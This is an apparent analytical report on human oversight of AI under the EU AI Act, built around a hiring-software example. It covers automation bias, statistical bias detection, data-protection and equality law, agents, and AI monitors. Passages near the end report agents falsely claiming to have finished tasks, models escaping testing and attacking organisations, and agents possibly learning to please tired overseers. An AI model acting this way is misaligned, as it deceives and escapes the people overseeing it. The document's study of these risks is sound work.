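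The experiment was much simpler than real hiring. The professionals saw six characteristics and no CV, and those in hiring earned about €6 on average. With so little money at stake, some may have chosen carelessly. But the researchers also made the bias unusually easy to resist by displaying it and warning people about it, which ordinary recruitment software would not do.

The "fair" AI was fair only in that it ignored two sensitive characteristics of each applicant. It still used income, which differs on average between men and women and so can partly stand in for gender. Experts at a workshop on the results questioned whether leaving out sensitive characteristics guarantees fairness.

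People sometimes follow biased advice much more closely. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a CV-screening experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, in which 528 participants worked with simulated AI that favoured candidates of particular races. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The two experiments suggest that how strongly biased advice influences people depends heavily on the task, and neither gives much reason to expect that overseers will reject it.

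### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits one's own stereotypes. Suppose the CV program wrongly rejects 20 strong men and 20 strong women. A recruiter who expects men to make better managers finds the men's rejections more surprising, checks them more carefully, and reverses ten of them but only five of the women's. The recruiter has cut the number of errors from 40 to 25 but made the process less equal, because 15 of the remaining errors affect women and 10 affect men.

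Dutch experiments that Gaudeul and colleagues cite tested for this pattern. Participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, so the problem may lie in how people take advice generally.

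When the researchers repeated the test with civil servants, they didn't find selective adherence. The test took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The researchers suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier result may simply not apply to officials.

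Some evidence comes from the economist Alex Albright's study of real bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score and a recommended default for each defendant. Judges were more likely to override a lenient default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar, moderate scores.

The Joint Research Centre's results on this point are mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But in their statistical analysis, people's preferences affected their choices about as strongly with either AI as without one. The experiment shows clearly that overseers bring their own biases to the task, but it is much weaker evidence that they use an AI's advice selectively to support those biases.

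### Recruiters who narrowed the gap

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search for candidates to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them 100 suggested candidates, whom they may use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies. For both the system and the recruiters, they divided the selection rate for available women by the rate for available men, so 1.0 means equal rates.

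| Selection process | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions, without human review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list and searched themselves | 0.81 |
| Recruiters' picks from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' own searches after using the list | 0.88 |
| All picks by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |

The recruiters reduced the AI's bias but didn't remove it. On the vacancies where they used the AI's list, its top suggestions scored 0.71 and the recruiters' picks from it scored 0.79. Recruiters who used the list also made slightly more equal selections than those who skipped it, but this comparison is less reliable because recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, partly according to how difficult the vacancy looked.

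Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters. Kaya and Bogers, one of whom works for the company, suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps unconsciously. A simpler explanation is that the AI had learned from a period when recruiters could see names and photographs, and that recruiters undid part of the old bias by reading the CVs carefully. If so, recruiters can reduce a bias without noticing it. Careful reading takes time, and these recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted about 23 people.

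Equal rates don't prove fairness, however, because the ratio doesn't account for whether the women and men were equally suited to each job. Recruiters also contacted men disproportionately in some fields where most candidates are women, including nursing and childcare.

### Why one reviewer rarely sees a bias

Even a recruiter who knows everyone's gender can rarely detect a bias from their own files. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and its program selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B. The test is how this gap compares with the differences that chance alone tends to produce. With n applicants in each group,

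gap in standard deviations = (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ √(0.30 × 0.70/n + 0.20 × 0.80/n)

For n = 1,000, the gap is about 5.2 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance. If the company divides the applications among 40 recruiters, each sees 25 from each group, and the gap for each recruiter is only about 0.8 standard deviations. On average, a recruiter sees seven or eight people selected from group A and five from group B, and about one recruiter in four sees group B do at least as well as group A. No recruiter therefore has a good reason to report a gap, even though the company's combined data provide overwhelming evidence of one.

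A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously when it reaches about two standard deviations, which here would require roughly 150 applicants from each group. The retailer's results are also hard to interpret because it has only ten interviews for 600 applicants. If 300 men and 300 women applied and it invited six men and four women, the gap would be about 0.6 standard deviations. Comparing the scores of all 600 applicants would reveal more.

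A statistical test can rule out chance as the cause of a gap between two groups of candidates, but it can't show what did cause it. Group A may have had more relevant experience, or the program may have undervalued group B's. To find out, someone has to examine the candidates' qualifications as well as the totals, and an audit is better suited to that than a recruiter working through the list.

### The data needed to detect bias

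An organisation can't compare groups unless it knows who belongs to them. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in September 2021, so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. To measure bias later, Kaya and Bogers had to infer many people's gender from their first names. The method was very accurate when it produced an answer, but it produced none for 5.5% of people in their test.

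Inferring ethnic origin, religion or disability is less reliable and legally riskier. The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing such data, along with data on health and sexual orientation. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU held that the prohibition also covers data that reveal these facts indirectly, so a retailer can't avoid it by guessing ethnic origin from surnames. The prohibition doesn't cover gender and age, so the retailer can record them under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

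Data protection law therefore restricts some of the information that is useful for complying with equality law. The original AI Act eased this conflict by letting providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it didn't give deployers the same permission. The AI Omnibus moved the rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary", but the final text kept "strictly".

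The conditions are still strict. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to correct the bias. It must restrict access and re-use, record why it needs the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It may not pass them to other parties. The retailer could therefore tell the software company that the program selects fewer minority applicants, but could not send it a file listing each applicant's ethnic origin.

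Extending the rule to deployers makes sense, because the retailer has the real applicants and the provider often has only test data. But Article 4a only permits the use of sensitive data and doesn't oblige applicants to disclose it. Suppose 60 of the 600 applicants belong to an ethnic minority and half of all applicants disclose their origin. The retailer would have 30 answers from the minority and 270 from everyone else. Even a gap as large as 30% against 20% would be only about 1.3 standard deviations, so the retailer might have to combine data from several years of vacancies. Yet the rule pushes it to delete that data.

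### Which outcome is lawful?

A recruiter who does discover a gap still has to work out whether it is unlawful. The EU's employment equality directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. They prohibit direct and indirect discrimination, but the legal test for each is different.

An employer discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably than it treats, or would treat, a comparable person because of a protected characteristic. The employer need not intend harm. Apart from narrow exceptions (wider ones for age), it can't justify such treatment, even with accurate statistics. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. An employer that relied on the generic AI's grade for gender would discriminate directly, even if the AI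 picked people who were better at sums.

Indirect discrimination involves a criterion that looks neutral but puts a group at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend the criterion if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. Suppose the CV program deducts points for any career break, a rule that affects more women than men. The retailer would have to show, for example, that recent experience matters for a store manager and that a less harmful test would not work as well. If the program deducted points specifically for maternity leave, that would be direct discrimination, which the retailer could not defend this way. A recruiter who sees only a low score can't tell whether the program deducted points for career breaks in general or for maternity leave specifically.

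There is also no fixed percentage at which a gap becomes evidence of discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British rule requiring two years' service before an employee could claim unfair dismissal. The CJEU thought this gap did not look considerable on the face of it, but added that a smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. It also told national courts to check that the figures covered enough people and didn't merely reflect chance.

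Correcting the result by hand can itself be unlawful. Suppose the recruiter sees six men and four women on the interview list and replaces a man with a lower-ranked woman to make the numbers equal. The man may have a claim for direct discrimination, because the recruiter chose her for being a woman. The law allows some positive action, but within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the CJEU rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for promotion where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances. Both cases concerned public employers with written rules, and a recruiter who acts without such a rule has less protection.

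Fixing the criterion is usually the safer remedy. If the career-break penalty has no good justification, the retailer should have it removed and rescore all 600 applicants, including men with career breaks. But a recruiter can't normally change the model, and overriding individual results, a power Article 14 requires, is a poor way to correct a biased criterion. The recruiter can still correct a low score that plainly misjudges someone's experience, and report the pattern.

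### What a human reviewer can still offer

Correcting bias is only one reason to involve a person. Corrêa and colleagues give two others: a person can be held accountable for a decision, which software can't, and a person can respond to someone's circumstances. They describe a teacher who speaks to a failing student and learns that the student has a learning disability, undiagnosed mental health problems or difficulties at home, such as caring for siblings. The teacher can then extend a deadline or arrange a different assessment, whereas a fixed standard would have failed the student.

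The same reasoning applies to a rejected job applicant, who may reasonably want another person to listen and explain the rejection, even if the decision stays the same. That wish is a matter of dignity and doesn't depend on whether the recruiter is more accurate than the program.

In some cases EU law requires attention to the individual. Employers must make reasonable accommodation for disabled people, including job applicants. A blind applicant may need a different test format, and someone has to ask which one, because the retailer can't work it out from an average score for similar applicants.

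The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also believed that they could judge a candidate's particular situation and softer qualities better than an AI. The experiment couldn't test this, because it reduced the interview to a questionnaire score. But German professionals favoured German applicants, which shows that sympathy can be uneven. A recruiter who once took two years off to care for a parent may understand the same gap in someone else's CV, but not think to ask about a gap with a less familiar cause.

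## Can people oversee systems that are unpredictable or fast?

Most of the overseers described so far reviewed a finished output, such as a score or a scan, usually before it had any effect. Oversight is harder when the overseer can't find out why a system produced its output, when the system acts faster than a person can react, or when it takes hundreds of steps by itself.

### Do explanations help?

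A hiring program can explain a score by showing how the score would change if the CV were different. The provider can check such an explanation with the ablation tests that Punzi and colleagues suggest, in which developers remove an item from a CV and measure the effect on the score. These tests work even with a closed model, whose developer keeps its inner workings secret.

The reasons a language model writes out are harder to trust. Research cited in *Regulating AI Agents* shows that they may not be the ones that shaped its behaviour. Even if an explanation accurately shows that the program took off 12 points for a two-year career break, the recruiter still has to decide whether the break makes someone a worse store manager.

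Explanations can also make people trust a system when they shouldn't. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people classified reviews as positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations didn't improve the results, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In another 2021 study, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple statistical model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. Cited sources had a similar effect on the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study.

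In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations did reduce over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. These conditions probably explain much of the difference between the studies. The recruiter, for example, can check "no trade certificate found" against the CV in seconds, but to check "limited leadership potential" they have to read the whole CV, and may still not know whether it is right.

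### When harm comes before anyone can react

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Staff noticed the problem but misdiagnosed it, and they made it worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

A simpler measure had worked two years earlier, in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. As the price of US share futures collapsed, the exchange's systems automatically paused trading for five seconds, under rules people had set beforehand. The price then steadied and began to recover. Nobody could have decided to pause trading in time during the crash itself.

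EU rules on algorithmic trading, which are separate from the AI Act, take a similar approach. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, a firm's systems must block orders that exceed preset limits on price and size, and must alert staff within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

Hiring software is slower, but it can still outrun a recruiter. How much it does before someone stops it is a matter of multiplication:

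actions before the stop = actions per minute × minutes needed to notice, decide and stop

If the program sends 60 rejections a minute and the recruiter takes five minutes to stop it, 300 applicants will already have received one. If the recruiter is twice as fast, 150 still will. If the program holds every email for a day before sending it, the recruiter can stop all of them.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that reviewing actions afterwards isn't enough when nobody can undo them and the remaining risk is unacceptable. The system then needs a way for people to intervene beforehand, such as a confirmation prompt. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that two common remedies may fail. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen the event that should trigger it, and restoring an earlier state works only if there is a safe one to return to.

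Some systems are too fast for a person to intervene. Software that disconnects part of an electricity grid to prevent a wider blackout may have less than a second to act. It can be high-risk because it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, but nobody can veto its individual decisions. People can still set the thresholds, test them and take the software out of service later. The driving rules similarly let a car stop itself when the driver hasn't responded. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that oversight may sometimes not be humanly possible. Article 14's words "as appropriate and proportionate" probably allow such software to act without a human veto, because waiting for one would make the grid less safe. They don't allow this for a program that sends rejection emails, because the emails can easily wait.

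### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions using other software, with little human involvement between them. According to Nannini and colleagues, a typical recruitment agent screens and ranks CVs, conducts first interviews by chat, books further interviews and drafts rejections. Such an agent is high-risk, like the CV program.

If such an agent took 40 steps for each of the retailer's 600 applicants, the recruiter would have 24,000 steps to check. At ten seconds a step, that would take about 67 hours, more than three times as long as reading every CV without the agent. The recruiter would therefore rely on a summary or skim the log.

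A summary can be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer system showed that they had not. A log is more reliable, but every step in it may look reasonable even when the overall result is not. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting it has a good reason, such as a full calendar, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. A recruitment agent could similarly give interview slots to whoever replies first. No single message would be unfair, but applicants who can't check their email during a shift would lose out.

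*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer complies with the wording of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. It probably doesn't comply with the wording either, because Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and someone who clicks through 24,000 steps isn't overseeing it effectively.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

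*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983, which is that operators get less practice as a system does more, yet have to take over when something unusual happens.

Oversight of AI agents starts to weaken when they ask for permission so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People also do less of the underlying work, so they lose skill and no longer know exactly what is going on. They then rely on shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for instance, assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

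Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents on people's reactions. If a developer counts every approval as a success, including those from tired overseers, later versions may produce more of what tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would make careful checking less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is under way. They also doubt that better logs and explanations would be enough, because people need attention and judgement to use them.

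The strongest evidence for this argument comes from decades of research on automation, which shows that people become less attentive when they rarely have to intervene. The evidence on lost skill is less direct, because it comes largely from people who use AI for their own work, including the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study, and not from people who have overseen agents for months. The training loop is a plausible hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as potential. But a permission prompt that appears 200 times a day is a poor safeguard even if only part of the argument is right.

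### Setting limits in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that the overseer do much of the work before the agent starts. Checking each action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, it argues, while a review of the overall pattern may come too late to prevent harm. The overseer should therefore write a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content. For the recruitment agent, it might look like this:

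- **Purposes.** Find suitable candidates for store manager. A fair search matters more than a quick one.
- **Limits.** The agent may read CVs, answer questions and propose interview times. It may not reject anyone or search for applicants on social media.
- **Considerations.** Applicants who work shifts should have the same chance of an interview as everyone else.
- **Triggers for handing over.** The agent must refer the case to the recruiter if an applicant mentions a disability, or if average scores shift suddenly.

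The recruiter later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. If shift workers lost out because they replied late, the recruiter can add a rule that interview slots stay open for two days. Repeating this review is essential to the proposal, since nobody can list every relevant consideration at the start.

Nannini and colleagues point out that telling a model not to delete files isn't a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction. Instead, the software that connects the agent to other systems should not give it a function for deleting files. An agent that must not reject applicants should therefore have no access to the tool that sends rejections. Considerations such as fairness to shift workers are much harder to enforce this way, so they depend more on the agent's behaviour and on later inspection.

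*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* acknowledges that its method could produce well-kept documents without real control. Its account of responsibility covers one person supervising one or more agents, but not several people sharing the job or an organisation acting as the overseer. This is a considerable limitation, because most deployers under the AI Act are organisations. The paper concludes that present agents don't seem to meet its technical conditions in any demanding sense. It recommends that, if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight, organisations postpone using them until they meet those conditions.

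### Does that satisfy Article 14?

The paper argues that its approach is compatible with Article 14, and matches its conditions to four of the five abilities. Inspecting the agent's records helps the overseer understand and monitor it. An agenda that states reasons in a usable form helps the overseer interpret what the agent did. The power to revise the agenda, along with triggers and technical barriers, helps the overseer override and stop the agent. The paper matches nothing to the fifth ability, awareness of automation bias. This omission is significant because a recruiter who hears from a well-behaved agent three times a week may easily trust it too much.

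Article 14(1) also requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". The paper treats writing the agenda as the first phase of use. This is convincing for instructions the retailer writes for each vacancy, but less so for limits the provider fixed before the sale. Those limits are still useful as oversight measures built in by the provider, but they don't give the recruiter control once the agent is running.

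A bigger obstacle is that the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation". A better rule for the next vacancy doesn't help an applicant whom the agent has already rejected. Preset limits can therefore meet Article 14 only if a person can also step in while the agent is working. The paper also presents advance oversight as a complement to intervention, and its triggers bring a person back in. But triggers cover only situations that someone anticipated, so the recruiter must also be able to intervene without one.

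It is also unclear whether a deployer that writes its own agenda would "substantially modify" the agent and so become its provider, a question *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* leaves open. Ordinary settings that the provider foresaw and tested shouldn't count as substantial modification, because otherwise the retailer would take on a provider's duties by being careful.

### Which of the five abilities survive?

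The hiring system that Punzi and colleagues examine extracts information from CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist. It is not a fully autonomous agent, because a human recruiter makes the final decision. The table compares it with an agent that also conducts chat interviews and sends rejections, on the assumption that both use a closed language model from another company.

| Ability | Program ranks, recruiter decides | Agent interviews and rejects |
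|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Mostly, if the provider reports test results and anomalies | Partly: overall results, but not every step |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Yes, though awareness may not prevent it | In principle, but the recruiter looks closely at few cases |
| Interpret the output | Partly, by comparing scores with CVs | Very little |
| Disregard, override or reverse it | Yes | Only if the agent holds its decisions back |
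| Stop the system safely | Yes | Yes, if there is a plan for unfinished cases |

Interpreting the system's output is the part of oversight that becomes hardest. With a ranking program, the provider can change one line of a CV and see how the score changes. A chat interview is much harder to test that way, because changing one answer may change the agent's later questions. Punzi and colleagues note that an open model allows more technical analysis, such as estimating how much each part of the input contributed. That would help the provider, but a recruiter would still struggle to say why a 30-message conversation ended in a rejection.

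People can only partly monitor an agent, because it can change without an update. Nannini and colleagues describe agents that build up memory between tasks or start to combine their tools in unexpected ways. They argue that a provider that can't trace such changes can't show that a high-risk agent still behaves as it did when assessed, and so isn't allowed to put it on the market. They wrote before the AI Omnibus, and their conclusion now applies to recruitment agents from December 2027.

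A stop button still works, but if the recruiter stops the agent after 200 of 600 interviews, the retailer has to decide whether to keep those results or start again with all the applicants.

Overriding and stopping the agent can therefore still be possible if it holds back actions that can't be undone. Monitoring still works for overall results, awareness of bias remains mainly as a formality, and interpretation largely fails. The obvious remedy is to take away the agent's power to reject applicants and have the recruiter read the interviews that matter. The agent would then do less by itself, and the retailer would save less time than advertised.

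### What Article 14 doesn't cover

Many agents aren't high-risk systems, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them. A coding agent might delete a company's customer database, and an accounting agent might pay the wrong supplier, but neither use appears in Annex III. Nannini and colleagues looked for other EU laws to fill this gap. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software but deals with its security, and the general law on consumer product safety probably doesn't cover stand-alone software. They conclude that no EU law sets safety requirements in advance for the harm such agents may cause in normal operation. The GDPR and liability rules can still apply, but they mostly don't require anyone to be able to stop the agent.

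Article 14 doesn't apply to general-purpose models themselves either. A language model becomes part of an AI system when somebody adds an interface and the tools for a task, and Article 14 applies only if that system is high-risk. Model developers have separate duties. Developers of the most advanced models must address systemic risks, which include AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The EU's code of practice lists loss of control among these risks. But *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the code offers little concrete guidance on supervising agents and doesn't discuss emergency stops for models.

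Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model from the whole Act before it reaches the market or anyone puts it into service. Testing in real-world conditions isn't exempt, but the Act's definition describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, a description that fits poorly when an agent leaves a closed test environment by itself. The exemption makes sense for a prototype that affects nobody outside the laboratory, but much less sense for an agent that can reach the internet.

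In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Act doesn't apply during testing but applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in November that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission has sent both companies requests for information and plans formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

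### Can AI monitor AI?

A second AI system can read every step an agent takes, which a recruiter cannot do. Mitchell and colleagues suggest automating checks that need no judgement, such as whether the agent stayed within its permissions. They also mention "guardian agents" that could alert an overseer whose attention seems to be slipping.

Suppose that 24 of the recruitment agent's 24,000 steps are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 262 steps, of which 22 would be harmful. At two minutes each, the recruiter could review the flagged steps in about nine hours, instead of spending 67 hours on the full log. But about 11 in 12 alerts would be false, so the recruiter might start to dismiss them. The monitor would also miss two or three harmful steps, which the recruiter would never see.

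The retailer could make the monitor more sensitive, but it would then raise more false alarms. Somebody has to decide how many missed errors are acceptable and what counts as harmful. A monitor can detect that the agent invites fewer women to interview, but a person still has to judge whether the reason is lawful. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes current explanation and compliance tools as early-stage support, not a replacement for human and institutional judgement. Article 14 of the Act requires oversight by "natural persons", so a monitoring program can be one of the measures a provider builds in but can't be the overseer.

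The monitor also needs checking. If it runs on the same model as the agent, the two may make the same mistakes. Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning is becoming harder. Spot checks on the steps the monitor didn't flag are unlikely to catch rare harmful steps. With only two or three harmful steps left among more than 23,000, a random sample of 200 has about a 2% chance of including even one.

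## What makes oversight work better?

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions. First, the overseer needs causal power, meaning that their intervention changes the outcome. A recruiter lacks it if the head of personnel ignores their corrections. Second, they need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and decide how to respond. Third, they need self-control, which includes the ability to pay attention, so a job too dull for a normal person to concentrate on fails this condition. Fourth, they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk and give proper weight to everyone's interests.

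On this account, someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. A retailer that gives the recruiter one afternoon to review 600 applications therefore can't claim that its oversight is effective or fairly blame the recruiter for the result.

Even a conscientious overseer can lack the right intentions when their duties conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who look less suitable on paper.

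### From conditions to measures

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has published two guides to putting such conditions into practice. The report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) adopts the four conditions and surveys ways to meet them. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. It cites no experiments for its items, so the table uses other research to show how well the evidence supports the main measures.

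| Measure | Condition it mainly serves | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's advice | Knowledge | Several experiments |
| Limits on workload | Knowledge, self-control | Mostly judgement; experiments on time pressure disagree |
| Passing uncertain cases to people | Knowledge | Experiments on some tasks |
| Independent second reviewers | Knowledge | Experiments and statistics |
| Planted errors | Self-control | Experiments on visual search |
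| Practice without AI | Knowledge | Judgement, with indirect evidence that skills fade |
| Protection from reprisal | Causal power, intentions | Judgement and case studies |

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Catalan prison officials use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend.

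In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge more accurately if they give their own verdict before seeing an AI system's assessment. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. In each case, seven witness statements all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A simulated AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. Half of the participants saw its assessment before giving their verdict, and half saw it afterwards. Across both experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them before giving their verdict.

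Agudo and colleagues describe similar results from two earlier studies. In one, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's and then answered again. In the other, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people who decided which ingredient had the most carbohydrate before seeing wrong AI advice were less likely to follow it, though some still did. Agudo and colleagues' first experiment used laypeople who each saw only one wrong assessment, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for an official after a year in the job.

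The main drawback is the extra time needed. A recruiter who must form a view of all 600 applicants before seeing any scores has to read all 600 CVs. The designs that best reduced over-reliance in earlier research were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Overseers can also become too attached to their first answer, as the radiologists reading knee scans did when they rejected correct AI results.

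Another option is to show people the evidence without a recommendation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw no recommendation stayed cautious about giving a positive answer, while those who saw one needed less evidence to give it. The two groups were about equally good at telling the cases apart. This suggests that a screen listing each applicant's relevant experience might preserve the recruiter's independent judgement better than a score would, without making the recruiter better at telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones.

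### How many reviewers does it take?

The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and rest periods after demanding decisions. It doesn't say what the maximum should be. Research on time pressure gives no general answer, because its effect on automation bias may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*. An organisation can still work out how many people it needs:

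reviewers = decisions per week × minutes per decision ÷ (60 × working hours per week)

Reviewing 10,000 decisions a week at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or about 29 full-time reviewers on a 35-hour week. At 30 seconds each, it takes about 83 hours, or between two and three reviewers. If an hour of work costs €30, a six-minute review costs €3 and a 30-second review costs 25 cents. These figures assume that reviewers spend the whole week reviewing. If meetings, training and breaks leave only 25 hours for it, the organisation needs 40 reviewers at six minutes per decision, or between three and four at 30 seconds.

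Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so a reviewer can read about 120 words in 30 seconds. That is enough time to check whether the list of qualifications includes a certificate that the program reported missing, but not to read an 800-word CV, which takes more than three minutes. In six minutes, a reviewer can read the CV, compare it with the job description and write down a reason. Six minutes isn't enough to call a former employer or read a benefits file with forty pages of medical evidence.

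An organisation that can't afford 29 reviewers may have the system pass only uncertain cases to people. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes how banks do this with a traffic-light model, which approves green applications, rejects red ones and sends yellow ones to risk analysts for a decision. One bank adviser recalled applicants on parental leave who seemed unlikely to get a mortgage until a caseworker agreed to process their application manually. HIIG's evidence comes largely from interviews, so it shows what analysts can add but not how often they are right.

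Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal version called conformal prediction. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set.

However, the guarantee normally holds only on average, and only if new cases resemble those used to calibrate the system. If 10% of applicants belong to a minority group, a system can reach 95% overall with 97% for the majority and only 77% for the minority. The EDPS report also warns against assuming that a system will detect an unusual case and hand it over to a person.

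Suppose the program gives 9,000 of its 10,000 decisions a high confidence score, and 2% of those are wrong, compared with 15% of the other 1,000. Reviewing only the other 1,000 at six minutes each takes about three reviewers instead of 29. But they see only 150 of the 330 errors, because the other 180 are among the high-confidence decisions.

### A second opinion

The checklist recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with legal or other serious effects. The report distinguishes two ways to do this. One reviewer can check the other's decision, which lets them discuss the case, or both can judge the case separately, as the AI Act requires for biometric matches. Separate judgements are more independent, but both reviewers have to read every file and the organisation needs a rule for disagreements.

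Having two people decide together isn't necessarily a safeguard. The report cites Jan Schikora's laboratory study of bribery and the four-eyes principle, in which pairs who discussed their decision behaved more corruptly than individuals did.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a cheaper arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this worked better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

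Suppose people are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then

accuracy = (0.80 × 0.90) + (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) × 0.80 = 0.928

The combination is right in 92.8% of cases, more often than either alone, and needs a second person in only 26% of them. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the combination is right 94.4% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. In practice, people and software also tend to make some of the same mistakes, because a badly written CV misleads both. The method therefore suits cases in which people and the system are about equally accurate but make different mistakes.

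### Staying alert and in practice

Airport X-ray machines sometimes show security staff a picture of a weapon that isn't in the bag. The software then tells them whether they spotted it. The EDPS report recommends this technique, called Threat Image Projection, as a model for other kinds of oversight, and the checklist calls for regular "anomaly injections".

Experiments support part of this idea. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they received feedback. The practice made people more willing to report a target without changing how well they could see one, so employers should expect more false alarms too. The EDPS report also cites research showing that people who experience system failures in training are less prone to automation bias.

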